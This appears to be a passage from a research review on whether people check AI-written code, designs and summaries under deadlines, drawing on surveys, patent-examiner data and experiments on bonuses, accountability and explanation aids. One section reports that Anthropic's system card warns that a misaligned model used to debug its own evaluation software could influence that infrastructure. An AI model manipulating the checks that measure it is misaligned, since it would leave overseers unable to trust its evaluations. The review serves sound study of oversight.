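Three studies from the second half of 2026 examined reviewers' experiences, either by asking them or by analysing what they had written. Agarwal and colleagues' work is mainly a theory of how AI changes code review, built from blog articles and Reddit discussions with the help of a language model. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed people from 31 countries who had experience of code review, many of them recruited from open-source projects. Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed and surveyed developers at a large multinational software company.

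| Study | Month in 2026 | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | May | Review records from shared projects | Behaviour |
| Yu and colleagues | June | 11,429 reviews by 400 people | Behaviour |
| Agarwal and colleagues, project records | July | 2,860 projects | Behaviour |
| Agarwal and colleagues, theory | July | 3,100 articles and discussions | Opinion |
| Rahman and colleagues | October | Survey of 239 people | Opinion |
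| Newman and colleagues | November | 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people | Opinion |

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. At the software company, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. 41% of respondents there felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. 42% said they felt this pressure more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often.

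Interviewees gave several reasons for the pressure, including the volume of work, not wanting to hold up colleagues, and authors who "want an approval, they don't want a review". One mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought such counts might carry more weight in performance reviews. So developers were under performance pressure as well as time pressure, and they didn't distinguish between the two in their answers.

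The most direct evidence on checking is that 35% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. For 47% this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and for 19% less often. These are self-reports, but they are harder to dismiss than complaints about colleagues because respondents were admitting their own lapses. Newman and colleagues also found that people who used AI for reviewing had slightly more difficulty keeping up. Overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI slows reviewers down.

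Reviewers need to know what a change is for, but with AI-written code the author may not know why it takes the form it does. At the software company, 49% of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain a change than before, while 26% said this happened less often. 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Of the 195 people who gave usable answers about changes in communication in Rahman and colleagues' survey, 38% described having to work out missing intent or context.

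Yet 47% of the developers at the software company said that pull request descriptions lacked needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Both results make sense if AI writes fuller descriptions of what the code does but leaves out why. The clinic team's lead might read an accurate statement that each account belongs to one patient, then ask the engineer why and get no answer.

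**Low-effort submissions.** In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 60.7% of respondents considered low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. Many had responded by setting conditions for reviewing AI-written changes. Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass first, and 57% wanted a clear description. Reviewers most often put off changes with vague, generic descriptions.

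This may be less of a problem among colleagues. Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained of authors who ignored their comments or wasted their time, but people in the larger survey reported both less often than before AI-assisted coding. The researchers chose most interviewees for their unusually high volume of reviews, but sampled the survey's recipients at random. The clinic team's lead can also walk over to the engineer's desk, which an open-source maintainer dealing with strangers can't do.

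At the software company, 56% found code review more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, a heavier load makes people less willing to review well, so they read less closely and understand less of the code, which makes the next review harder. This loop is plausible, but it comes from what people wrote online, and some of them sell review tools. Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims to test.

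Fatigue also complicates the dispute over the review records, because a tired reviewer might approve a change without trusting the AI or having a habit of approving. Unlike habit, fatigue should ease after rest, so comparing busy and quiet weeks would also help distinguish the two.

### Suspicious answers, lenient records

Reviewers described themselves as wary in the surveys but became more approving in the GitHub records. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing people would be to accept a change without further explanation if its automated tests had passed. For refactoring, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written change and only 19.7% an AI-written one. Even for documentation, the share fell from 85.4% to 66.9%. The question about AI always came second and asked about further *human* explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

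People may be stricter when answering a questionnaire than when reviewing work at the end of the day. That would fit habituation, since a reviewer who approves by reflex might still believe in careful review. But the survey also came after the records, and reviewers may have become more cautious in between. The two groups probably overlapped only a little, although Rahman and colleagues recruited some people from the dataset that Yu and colleagues used.

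The surveys also suggest more innocent reasons for the signs in the records. Some reviewers said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, since there was nobody to teach. Another 13.4% said they now review AI-written changes last, which would lengthen the delay. At the software company, 71% had shifted towards asking about design and intent. One comment asking how parents book for their children is a better check of a booking feature than five comments about variable names.

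The records are good evidence that reviewing behaviour changed in 2025, and the surveys are good evidence that many reviewers feel overloaded. It is still reasonable to suspect habituation. Neither the records nor the surveys show that more faults got through review, or how much of the change a lighter workload would have prevented.

### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives its examiners different amounts of review time according to a fixed schedule, which no one does for code reviewers. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching for earlier inventions and publications. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the schedule to study what happens when review time falls. They first released the study in 2014, long before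 AI-written applications.

An examiner's hours depend on the technology and on their pay grade. Each promotion cuts the time for an application by roughly 10% to 15%, as these examples from the 2014 version by Frakes and Wasserman show:

| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
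| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

Simply comparing senior and junior examiners would be misleading, because those who stay long enough to become senior may have been more lenient from the start. Frakes and Wasserman instead followed the same examiners through their promotions, using over a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Three features of the office helped them to isolate the effect of time:

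- Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so examiners don't receive easier ones after a promotion.
- Examiners also get pay rises that don't change their hours, which helps to separate the effect of time from that of higher pay.
- Promotions don't come after a fixed number of years, so an examiner's experience and hours don't change in step.

As patent examiners got less time, they searched less for prior art, granted more patents, and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare because they require combining several sources. When examiners' time fell by about half, grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 15% to 28%. These figures imply that the grant rate rose from about 67% to perhaps 77% to 86%.

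More grants could be an improvement if examiners had previously been too strict. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the inventors had also obtained patents from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. A smaller share of the US patents granted after promotions cut examiners' time had succeeded at those offices, which suggests that the additional patents were weaker than average. The study of GitHub reviewers has no comparable outside measure of quality.

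Senior examiners also get less supervision, which could account for some of the change at GS-13 and GS-14. Examiners at GS-13 can sign off some decisions alone, and those at GS-14 can sign off all of them. Promotions below GS-13 reduce the hours allowed without changing who signs off, so the effects of time and supervision can be partly separated.

At least in the patent office, lack of time seems to explain leniency better than habit does. In some of the analyses, examiners granted fewer patents as they gained years of experience, then suddenly granted more when promotions cut their review time. If reviewing many applications had made them lenient by habit, grants should have risen with experience.

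Patent law pushes hurried examiners towards approval, because an examiner has to grant an application unless they set out a reason for rejecting it. Code review often has a similar bias, because a reviewer can approve with a click but has to explain an objection. But a reviewer can also leave a pull request waiting, which may partly explain why delays on GitHub grew. Naito treats the patent study as evidence that review becomes more lenient when each item gets less time. That seems reasonable for a team whose workload is permanently too high. The study is weaker evidence about a single Friday deadline, because the promoted examiners had less time for every application after their promotion.

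### Accounts from Anthropic and Amazon

Organisations rarely publish accounts of AI-written work that they used in a hurry. The AI company Anthropic published one in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, says that Anthropic acknowledges using the model, when time was short, to debug the software used to evaluate it. The acknowledgement is in a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's warning that a misaligned model could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

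This is an unusually clear case of time pressure leading an organisation to use AI in the check itself. The clinic team would be doing something similar if, on Thursday night, its engineers let the coding tool repair the tests for code the tool had written. But the passage describes a risk, not a fault that got past the check, and people may still have reviewed the AI's fixes.

In March 2026 Amazon called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages whose cause is in dispute. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting, and Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes from it. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four serious incidents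 on the retail website in one week, and inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly one, and has said publicly that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems should have contained. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* summarises the company's position as being that the AI had not written faulty code, but an engineer had acted on its inaccurate advice. Acting on wrong advice is still overreliance in the sense used here, whoever is to blame for the size of the outage. None of these reports mentions a deadline, so the case shows missing checks but not time pressure.

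Amazon's response depends on how much reviewing its engineers can do. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that, according to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. The article adds that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, so the remaining staff might have less time for the extra reviews. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced that the company had also revised its description of a software engineer's job in October 2026 to stress outcomes over the choice of tools. This change could encourage engineers to check AI output if managers count later outages as part of an engineer's outcome, but would do less if they count only what the engineer released.

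## Surveys of architects, designers and other professionals

Architects and designers keep few public records like GitHub's, so most figures on how they use AI come from surveys. These surveys show fairly clearly how fast AI has spread, but they contain much less about checking its output and very little about deadlines.

### AI use among architects and surveyors

The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) has surveyed architects about AI every year since 2024. The 2026 figures below come from a summary by two lawyers, *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* (Croft and Benz, 2026), and the 2025 figures come from the institute's own report (RIBA, 2025).

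| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All practices using AI at least occasionally | 59% | 74% |
| Small practices | 48% | 63% |
| Medium-sized practices | 64% | 84% |
| Large practices (50 or more staff) | 83% | over 90% |
| Practices with an AI policy | 15% | 19% |

Practices counted as using AI "at least occasionally" may use it very little. In 2025, only 14% of practices used AI on most or all of their projects, and 24% used it only on an occasional project.

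In 2026, 73% of respondents who used AI said it had improved productivity, but only 17% agreed that it had improved their designs. Practices may be using the time they save to take on more work. They may also be using AI for tasks that have little effect on the design, since 32% of AI users used it to help with practice management. The other 83% didn't necessarily think AI made no difference to their designs, because respondents could also give a neutral answer.

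Croft and Benz also report that 40% of AI users now have it check designs against standards and regulations. Someone still has to find out whether its results are right. In RIBA's survey a year earlier, half of the AI users disagreed that it had made their specifications more accurate, and 16% agreed. RIBA didn't report whether doubts about accuracy led anyone to check more.

The closest measure of checking in the architects' surveys is the share of practices with an AI policy. In 2026, 19% of practices had a documented policy, 17% were developing one and 15% planned to. Among large practices, 56% had one. The rise from 15% to 19% in practices with a policy is too small to mean much. Even if 500 randomly chosen practices had answered each year, the margin of error on that four-point rise would be almost five points.

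Whether a practice has a policy is also weak evidence of whether it checks AI output. The director of a three-person practice may look at every drawing without a written rule, and staff at a 200-person practice may not have time to follow the rule they have.

*AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), an announcement from the Construction Industry Council, reports that 59% of architects in the 2026 survey think AI will reduce staff numbers across the profession, and 61% think it will make it harder for people early in their careers to gain essential skills. If both groups are right, practices will have fewer people to review AI output, and some of them will be less able to do it. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants in 1983. But these are forecasts, and the announcement says there is no clear evidence yet of job cuts across the sector.

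Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) report on a larger survey by RICS, the professional body for surveyors, whose work includes valuing property and managing building costs. It received 3,148 responses from around the world. About two-thirds of respondents in construction and more than three-quarters in commercial property said their organisations used AI. In both sectors, 39% said their organisations were running early pilots, while 19% in construction and 29% in commercial property reported regular use for specific processes.

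RICS's professional standard on the responsible use of AI took effect in March 2026. In a RICS survey from the first quarter of that year, 43% of respondents in construction said their organisation was not aligned with the standard, compared with 32% in commercial property. Most of them hadn't heard of it, and some of these organisations may have adopted it since. One respondent worried that newly qualified colleagues were "blindly trusting" AI. Several of the interview accounts of unverified work are also complaints about other people.

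### How far designers trust AI output

UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026) covers 1,478 designers and other people who build software, surveyed in March and April 2026. All but one answered a question about how far they trust AI output in their workflow:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Don't use AI output | 2.4% |
| Exploration only | 29.2% |
| First drafts, edit heavily | 34.2% |
| Review before shipping | 24.7% |
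| Ships with minor tweaks | 8.1% |
| Full trust, no oversight | 1.4% |

More than 1.4% of designers may let AI output through unchecked. UX Tools combines the fourth and fifth answers and describes them as trust "with review", but a person can make minor tweaks without reviewing the work. A person can also edit heavily without checking the design, since the clinic team's designer could rewrite every sentence on the AI's screens and still leave in the error of allowing only one patient per account. Errors can also get through when designers use AI for "exploration only". The clinic's concept screens were exploration, and their mistake ended up in the code.

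The same survey included a question on vibe coding, defined as using AI to generate working code that the user may not fully understand. It took up most or nearly all of the building time of 31.1% of respondents, while 37.7% did none. Someone who doesn't understand the code can still try the product, but can't review how it stores a password. Much of this code may be for prototypes that never reach a customer. UX Tools has published the anonymous individual answers, so researchers could find out whether the heaviest vibe coders are also the ones who say they review before shipping.

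Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026), produced with the venture investor Foundation Capital, draws on a survey of more than 900 designers. Half had shipped AI-generated code to a live product. Unreliable output was the challenge respondents named most often. The published findings don't show whether an engineer or anyone else reviewed the code before it shipped.

Some of the other results concern the conditions for checking:

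- 20% of designers said AI had reduced collaboration, up from 5% a year earlier. Several described spending more time on prompts and less with teammates, which leaves fewer chances for a colleague to object.
- 73% felt rising expectations about output, quality and speed. Higher expectations of quality are a reason to check more, and higher expectations of speed a reason to check less, so it is a pity that the figure combines them.
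- Only 8% of leaders said their company had changed its performance metrics. The pressure that designers feel therefore probably comes mostly from informal expectations.

### When people say they thought critically

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They came from many occupations, including computing and design. The survey gets closer to what people do because it asked each participant to describe three real tasks. The researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones.

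For each task, people said whether they had thought critically and explained why or why not. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

Respondents reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. This figure does not measure how often they checked AI output, because some counted setting a goal or rewriting a prompt as critical thinking, which happens before there is any output to check. In some of the examples where they reported none, the answer may not have mattered much.

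People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves or evaluate the result. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, point out that general trust in generative AI was not a significant predictor. This makes it hard to infer checking from the UX Tools figures, which are about AI output in general. A product manager may distrust AI in general and still be confident that it can summarise twelve interviews.

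The survey can't show whether confidence in the AI makes people less critical. People may be confident because the AI is good at that task, or because they seldom look for mistakes and so seldom find any, which would be Vaughan's normalisation of deviance in a single person.

Lee and colleagues also sorted people's written answers by how they had evaluated the output:

| Method | People who described it, of 319 |
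|---|---|
| Used clear criteria, such as whether the code ran | 125 (39%) |
| Compared the output with other sources | 114 (36%) |
| Used their own judgement, such as whether advice was realistic | 77 (24%) |
| Looked up the sources that the AI cited | 23 (7%) |

These figures are probably too low, since respondents didn't have to list every method they used. Respondents mentioned clear criteria more often than personal judgement. This may be because people check most where checking is easiest, but the mix of tasks could also explain it.

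The reasons people gave for not thinking critically fall under awareness, motivation and ability. Some saw no need to, and some couldn't improve an answer in an unfamiliar field. Lee and colleagues put time pressure under motivation, along with the feeling that checking wasn't part of the job. That seems wrong for at least some cases, because the clinic team's lead could be as motivated as anyone and still run out of time.

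Some workers blame lack of time for not checking AI output, but their answers don't show how many would have checked it if they had had another hour. People also find it easier to say they were too busy than to admit they didn't want to make the effort.

### What people say should happen

Other surveys mix reports of what people do with opinions about what they should do. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), 39 of 44 respondents from software organisations said that humans should remain in control of final decisions, but only 23 (52%) said that experts individually reviewed AI outputs. With so few respondents, the 52% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Some of those who did not report expert review may have relied on automated tests.

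HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports on a company survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. Of these, 17% said AI could run with minimal human involvement, 35% wanted light review and 35% wanted dedicated oversight. These are opinions about how AI ought to run, and the respondents who want dedicated oversight may work in offices where nobody has time to provide it.

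People may also overstate how careful they are without lying, especially when their own professional body is asking. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, although those who had the AI throughout judged fewer sources correctly. Lee and colleagues first gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, which made the question clearer but may also have hinted at the right answer. Even so, participants reported no critical thinking in 41% of the examples they gave, so asking anonymously about one task can evidently avoid some of this overstatement.

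### Who answers

Most of these surveys used self-selected samples. Just under 500 people answered the architects' survey in 2025, and RIBA calls the results a "very good indication" but not definitive. The 2026 survey used an open link, which CIAT, the professional body for architectural technologists, shared in its notice *RIBA AI Survey 2026* (2026).

People who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 590 of every 1,000 practices use AI, and 40% of users answer but only 20% of non-users. The survey would get 236 answers from users and 82 from non-users, so measured AI use would be 74% rather than the true 59%. A change in who answered could therefore in principle explain the whole rise since 2025, but this is unlikely because RICS found a similar trend in construction, where AI use rose from just over half of respondents to about two-thirds in a year.

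UX Tools recruited respondents through its newsletter, social media and its sponsors' networks, so it probably reached unusually many people who enjoy trying new tools. Freelancers and other independent workers made up 17.9% of respondents, and many of them have no colleague to review their work.

The organisations behind the surveys often have a commercial interest too. Microsoft sells AI tools, and venture investors profit when technology companies grow. This doesn't make the answers false, and Microsoft's researchers published a result unflattering to its products. The interest is more likely to affect which questions the organisations ask and which answers become headlines. UX Tools, for example, announces that time is the biggest thing holding designers back from AI. It means time to learn the tools, which 55.7% chose, only slightly more than the 52.2% who chose output quality. The headline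 could easily be mistaken for evidence about deadlines.

### A better question about deadlines

None of the published results from these surveys compares how much the same people check with and without a deadline. Asking "Do you check less when you're busy?" would not help much, because it invites people to describe the kind of worker they think they are. It would be better to ask about the last AI output that they passed to a colleague or released:

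1. What was it, and who was going to use it?
2. How many working hours were left before it was due?
3. What did you do to find out whether it was fit for use? The options would include opening the source material, running tests, asking a colleague, reading it through, and nothing.
4. How long did that take, and how long would a proper check have taken?

Asking about the *last* output stops people from choosing an example they are proud of. The fourth question measures time pressure directly. An extra question about what was at stake would help separate time pressure from performance pressure.

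The timing of these questions matters as much as their wording. Researchers should ask the same people on the day of a handoff, in the week of a release and again in quieter weeks afterwards. They could then compare each person's answers over time, so the comparison wouldn't be distorted by careful people who may end up on calmer teams. Answers from the quieter weeks would also help to distinguish Hollnagel's account, in which people resume their checks when they have time, from Vaughan's, in which they don't.

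If people checked 60% of AI outputs in quiet weeks and 45% just before a release, a survey would need only about 170 independent answers from each kind of week to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Answers from the same person or team are not independent, so the number needed would depend on how alike they are. Researchers should choose respondents at random from a membership list or a company's staff rather than survey whoever clicks on a link.

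Researchers should also check some of the answers against the logs. If 80% of product managers say they opened the transcripts and the logs show that 60% did, the survey overstates checking by 20 points. A constant overstatement would do little harm, because the difference between busy and quiet weeks would stay the same. But if people exaggerate more after a rushed week, perhaps out of guilt, the survey could show no effect of deadlines even where there was a large one.

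## Tests of measures meant to keep people checking

A good survey could show a team how much its checking falls before a deadline, but not what to do about it. Researchers have tried paying people to work things out for themselves, holding them accountable for their decisions and giving them quicker ways to check. Professional bodies, engineers and academics have also proposed rules on sign-off, review and record-keeping. Some of these rules are already in force, but there is much less evidence on whether they work than there is for the measures researchers have tried.

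Few of the tests gave some people less time than others, so judging how each measure would hold up under a deadline takes some inference. One exception is having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with timers, but it is unclear from their test whether answering first protects anyone.

### Paying people to do their own work

In the model by Holstein and colleagues, people accept an AI's answer that is worse than their own would be because working it out takes effort. A bonus for getting the answer right independently can make up for that effort. If *b* is the bonus and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings, the person accepts the AI's answer when:

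P_AI ≥ P_H + (b × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

In the earlier example, where the clinic team's designer would get the booking rules right 90% of the time, an effort cost of 1.5 lowered the threshold for accepting the AI's rules to 75%. A bonus of 1.67 moves the threshold back to 90%, because the expected bonus (0.9 × 1.67, or about 1.5) cancels the effort cost. Too large a bonus replaces overreliance with underreliance. A bonus of 3, for example, raises the threshold to 102%, so the designer would do the work by hand even if the AI were certain to be right.

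Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted pictures. For each one, participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. They could accept the answer or choose to solve the picture themselves, which hid the AI's answer and showed a list of 16 options. The researchers assigned 60 people at random to each of three pay schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

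- **No bonus:** 6p for each right answer.
- **Flat bonus:** 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve the picture.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3p for each right answer, plus 6p for solving the picture, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

People had previously identified a third of the pictures better than the AI, and the AI had done better on another third. Accepting the AI's answer on pictures in the first third counts here as overreliance.

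| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
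| Pictures finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced overreliance, but only the targeted one improved accuracy on the pictures where people do better than the AI. The targeted bonus paid for effort on pictures the AI was likely to get wrong. The flat bonus paid just as much on pictures the AI was almost certain to get right, where the easiest way to earn it was to click "solve" and enter the answer the AI had just shown. Some participants admitted doing this. Not every matching answer was copied, since people who solve a picture themselves will often agree with the AI. But the flat-bonus group also finished the most pictures, as one would expect if people were copying.

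The accuracy gains are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The paper reports the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% as highly significant, but it is a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance with 60 people in each group. The evidence that people accepted the AI's answers less often overall is much stronger, with a fall of more than 1.3 standard deviations for either bonus.

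The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished in the five minutes gives roughly 16 right answers without a bonus, 17 with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one. By this measure the flat bonus did best, even though people gamed it.

Design teams would struggle to copy the scheme because it needs a known right answer and an AI whose confidence reflects how often it is right. Holstein and colleagues expect it to be harder to use where quality is subjective or results take a long time to appear, which is the case for concept screens. The scheme would also have done little about the missing family accounts, because a model can attach low confidence only to sentences it has written, and it wrote none about the three patients it left out.

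A team could pay for each fault found instead, but the reward has to rise as AI improves and faults become rarer. Suppose a check takes effort worth £5 to the reviewer and always finds any fault. To make checking worthwhile, the reward per fault has to be £50 if one draft in ten is faulty and £500 if one in a hundred is. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues more generally that keeping people vigilant gets more expensive as AI improves. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

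### Having to explain a decision

People can distrust a machine and still fail to check it. Students in Skitka's first flight-simulator experiment thought the automated aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested whether people would check more if they expected to have to justify their actions. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid hadn't announced and followed fewer wrong instructions. The reduction in missed events is the more useful result for the clinic team, because training had not reduced them in Skitka's experiment with two-person crews.

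The effect of accountability probably depends a great deal on what people are accountable for. If the clinic's managers ask the lead on Monday whether the booking feature works for patients, the lead has a reason to open the transcripts, but if they ask only whether it went out on Friday, the lead is equally accountable and has a reason to skip them.

The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable, which had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply be more conscientious, in which case making others feel accountable might not change how they fly. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, so that a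 researcher's instructions add little, and the same could be true of experienced designers.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, also points out that in the earlier experiments the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure, and that most sessions were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with a computer agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that no data was being collected. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores. But they didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it isn't clear that expecting the interview made anyone feel more accountable. The group that believed no data was being collected may also have taken the game less seriously.

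Reminding people that they are responsible seems weaker than asking them for an explanation. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring, participants chose job candidates using an AI dashboard and could open more detailed pages to verify its assessments. They verified more when told about the system's errors, but not when told that the decision was their responsibility. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* adds that information about error rates led people to choose suitable candidates more often. A clinic team could apply this result by writing "two of our last ten summaries left something out" at the top of each AI summary instead of "you are responsible for this brief".

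None of these four experiments used generative AI. A student in the flight simulator can point to a gauge when explaining a decision, but a product manager who has read only an AI summary can still explain fluently why it seemed reasonable. It would be useful to ask the manager which transcripts they opened.

Wilkins also cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. A review meeting after a bad release comes too late for that release, though it may affect the next one. Under a deadline, the product manager needs to know on Monday morning that someone will ask about the transcripts.

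Accountability gives people a stronger reason to check but no more time to do it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it would raise the loss a reviewer attaches to a missed error. The busiest reviewer in the earlier table spent no time on a draft with a 15% risk of error. If accountability doubled the loss from 10 to 20, that reviewer would take about 12 minutes from other work in the queue to check the draft, cutting the risk to 10%.

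### Making the check quicker

An aid that makes checking twice as fast would do better in the same model. With the loss still at 10, the busy reviewer would get the same reduction in risk by spending only six minutes on the draft.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Earlier experiments had often found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Some researchers blamed cognitive bias, but Vasconcelos and colleagues pointed out that many explanations take about as much effort to check as the task itself. In a series of experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Higher pay also reduced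 it.

By this reasoning, a tool that makes checking easier could lead people to check more. But an explanation of a maze solution is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a highlighted path runs into a wall. Few explanations of an interview summary are as easy to verify.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared aids for a task closer to office work. An AI had extracted facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of these with plausible wrong answers, so that about 30% were wrong. They then asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each, using one of three things:

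- the whole article
- the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer
- an explanation of the answer written by an AI, without the article

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
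| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The first three rows are published averages, and the last two follow from them. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, the share of correct judgements minus the share of answers accepted equals 0.3 × (1 − 2*w*). For the AI explanation, the difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so *w* is about 60%.

AI explanations almost halved the time people took to judge each answer and more than doubled how often they accepted wrong ones. This effect is hard to see in the overall share of correct judgements, because most of the answers were right and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. They were as confident in their judgements as the other participants, and they placed more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

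In ten minutes at these speeds, the product manager could judge about 13 answers with the whole article, 18 with the paragraphs and 24 with the explanations. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the manager would accept about one wrong answer with either the article or the paragraphs, and about four with the explanations. The paragraphs look like the best aid for someone in a hurry, because they take less time than the article and don't lead people to accept more wrong answers. However, people using the paragraphs reject more right answers, which somebody then has to redo.

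The prompt may explain part of the damage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the prompt asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. The result therefore shows that it is dangerous to treat an AI's argument *for* an answer as an independent check. A stronger model told to look for mistakes might help people more, provided they could also see the source.

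*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports showing people the sources for AI answers. In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from prepared AI answers. Providing sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than sources did, but didn't give the same protection against wrong ones.

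Neither experiment shows that people under a deadline would use a quicker check. Irons and colleagues set no time limit and excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the material, so they measured how well people check once they have decided to. Their participants also looked for wrong details, not omissions. A tool that showed the clinic team the interview passages closest to each sentence in the summary would bring up the patients the summary mentioned. The product manager would find every sentence well supported and still not learn about the three patients who book for relatives.

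People judged answers that were lists or summaries significantly more accurately with the whole article than with an AI explanation. For simple facts such as a location, the choice of aid made no clear difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the team could use passages to check names and dates and should keep the full transcripts for the brief.

### Rules for surveyors and architects

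A professional body can require its members to check AI output even before anyone has found a bonus or tool that works. RICS published its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), in September 2025, and it took effect on 9 March 2026. It covers AI output that has a material impact on a surveyor's service, including summaries that the surveyor relies on when writing a report.

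For such output, the surveyor or firm must decide whether it is reliable and put the decision in writing. The document has to contain:

- any assumptions they made
- their main concerns about reliability, and the reason for each
- whether anything could be done to lessen each concern
- a conclusion on whether the output is fit for its intended purpose

A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for using the output. On the clinic team, the same rule would settle whether the product manager or the lead is responsible for the summary. Requiring written reasons is also closer to the accountability that worked in the simulator than only reminding people that they are responsible.

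But a hurried person could complete the document without checking much. Without anyone opening a transcript, the product manager could truthfully write that the summary might leave out unusual patients, that reading the transcripts would lessen this concern, and that the summary is still fit for use. The standard requires people to consider what could be done, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify how much of the source material they must read.

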